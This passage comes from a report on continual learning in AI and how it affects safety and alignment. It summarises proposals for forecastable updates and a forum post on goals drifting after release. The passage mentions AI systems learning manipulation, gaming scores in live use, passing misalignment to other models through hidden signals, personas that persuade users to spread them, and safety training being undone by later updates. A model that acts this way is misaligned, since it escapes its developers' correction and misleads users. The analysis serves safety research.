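Developers could also choose learning methods that are easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive updates; gated adaptation, which stops a system from learning beyond the period that forecasts cover; and circuit-breakers, which pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track the system. For general-purpose AI, all three are still proposals, though parts of them exist elsewhere.

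| Remedy | Closest thing already tried | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contractive updates | Jadhav and colleagues' robot monitor, with a penalty that pulls it back towards its original settings | Proof that a large language model's updates shrink differences in behaviour |
| Gated adaptation | Resetting the weights after each session, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment | A measured limit on how far ahead forecasts are reliable |
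| Circuit-breakers | Cursor's tests before release and Xie's trial period for each change | A trigger based on loss of predictability instead of a drop in scores |

Contraction makes a system lose what it has learned unless new data repeat it. If each update shrinks every difference between two copies to 0.9 of its size, it also shrinks the difference that a useful lesson made. After 44 updates without repetition, less than 1% of the lesson's original effect is left, which defeats the purpose of continual learning. A developer might get around this by making general habits contractive and keeping facts in a separate store, but would then have to forecast changes to the store separately. A contractive system can also settle reliably on bad behaviour.

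Whether a capable general-purpose system can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors is unknown, and Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it may be impossible.

### Whether goals could change after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a language model that keeps learning may end up with different goals from those its developer trained into it. The post gives three ways this could happen.

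One problem is uncontrolled generalisation. A developer can choose training data that encourage good behaviour, but a deployed system learns from whatever job it is given, which nobody chose for its effect on the system's character. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative after years in sales.

This is the best-supported of the three. Training on simulated users' approval produced manipulation, training on insecure code produced broad misbehaviour, and Composer learned to avoid bad scores in live use. But these studies measured behaviour, and a model can learn a bad habit without acquiring a goal that it pursues in new situations. The insecure-code result, known as emergent misalignment, comes closer to showing such a goal because the misbehaviour appears on unrelated questions.

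The post proposes better character training, meaning training in stable traits and values, in the hope that it will make models harder to change. It also suggests repeating a little of this training before each redeployment. A simpler form of the same idea, adding examples of refusals, has had mixed results.

The second way is reflection on objectives. An agent may notice that two of its goals conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and rank one above the other. It may also replace several values with one simpler principle, as a person does when they give up everyday morality for utilitarianism. A learning agent could save such a conclusion and act on it from then on.

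The post gives reasons to expect this but no example of a deployed agent that has done it, and it acknowledges that other researchers disagree. An agent could think hard about how to reach a goal without questioning the goal, and well-trained values might survive reflection or even improve. Agents can already store a conclusion using today's memory features, but nobody has shown that they would revise their main objectives and then follow the revision consistently.

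Goals could also spread between copies that share a memory or receive the same weight updates. According to the post, the most worrying goals are likely to spread best because, as Alex Mallen argues, an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its goals on that other agents lack. In the post's closest real example, which is indirect, some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the persona in other conversations.

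Experiments support parts of this chain. Biased memories change what agents do, and one model can pass misalignment to another through innocent-looking numbers. How far a trait spreads depends on how many other copies each affected copy passes it to. If the average is 0.9, the trait dies out, but if it is 1.1, the trait keeps spreading until there are no more copies to affect. No study cited in the post estimates this number for a deployed system.

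The three ways could reinforce one another. For example, an agent might pick up a bad tendency while doing its tasks, turn it into a principle and write it into a shared memory. Each could also act alone, so weak evidence for reflection doesn't weaken the case for uncontrolled generalisation.

### Safety training as the last change

The same post argues that continual learning takes away the "last-mover advantage" of safety measures. Today, a developer freezes the weights after safety training, so no later training can reverse its effects. If learning continues, every later update may undo them.

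The experiments on refusals support this claim well for weights. The post also applies the claim to removing dangerous information from training data. A model that never read about a weapon can still learn about it from users, and an attacker could supply the information one harmless-looking piece at a time. Tests before release are also less reliable, because testers can invent months of memories for an agent but will struggle to reproduce how each memory led to the next.

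Developers can apply safety measures after every update, however, not only at the beginning. If they end each update cycle with safety training and a test, they still make the last change before each release. Filters on the system's output also still come last. When an agent stores its lessons as text, a filter can check what it has retained. Developers completely lose the advantage of acting last only if updates go live without any of these checks.

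According to the post, the danger is much greater when people can't read the updates and when the updates are unbounded, so that the system can move arbitrarily far from the tested version. The post describes companies as somewhat unlikely to release such systems to the public. But it also says that others will probably release open versions, which may put pressure on the companies, and that hard research tasks may require changes to the weights that go beyond what notes can hold.

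### Whether small updates are easier to reverse

Frequent learning could also make a system safer. According to the post, a developer who sees an agent misbehave in a new situation could quickly correct it with further training, whereas the usual fix today is to edit its instructions. If the agent's memories were readable, developers could check what it has retained. The software could also hold back each update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on.

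Small updates can make a fault easier to trace. Suppose a model has been updated 144 times in a month and now refuses too little. If the developer kept every checkpoint and the fault has persisted since it appeared, testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of the updates contains the cause. Repeating this finds the responsible update in at most eight tests. With a single large release, such as the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, the same search could only trace the fault to the release as a whole.

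The search fails if no single update is responsible, for example when 144 updates each cause a loss of 0.1 points. It also depends on people checking the updates, and nobody checks updates that arrive every five hours as carefully as a major release, even though a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

Reversing an update may not reverse its effects. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent ran with an edited description of itself and accumulated 50 memories. When the researchers restored the original description, the agent's behaviour stayed almost as far from its starting point as it had been under the edited one. They suspect the remaining memories were the cause, but the result is preliminary and comes from one run.
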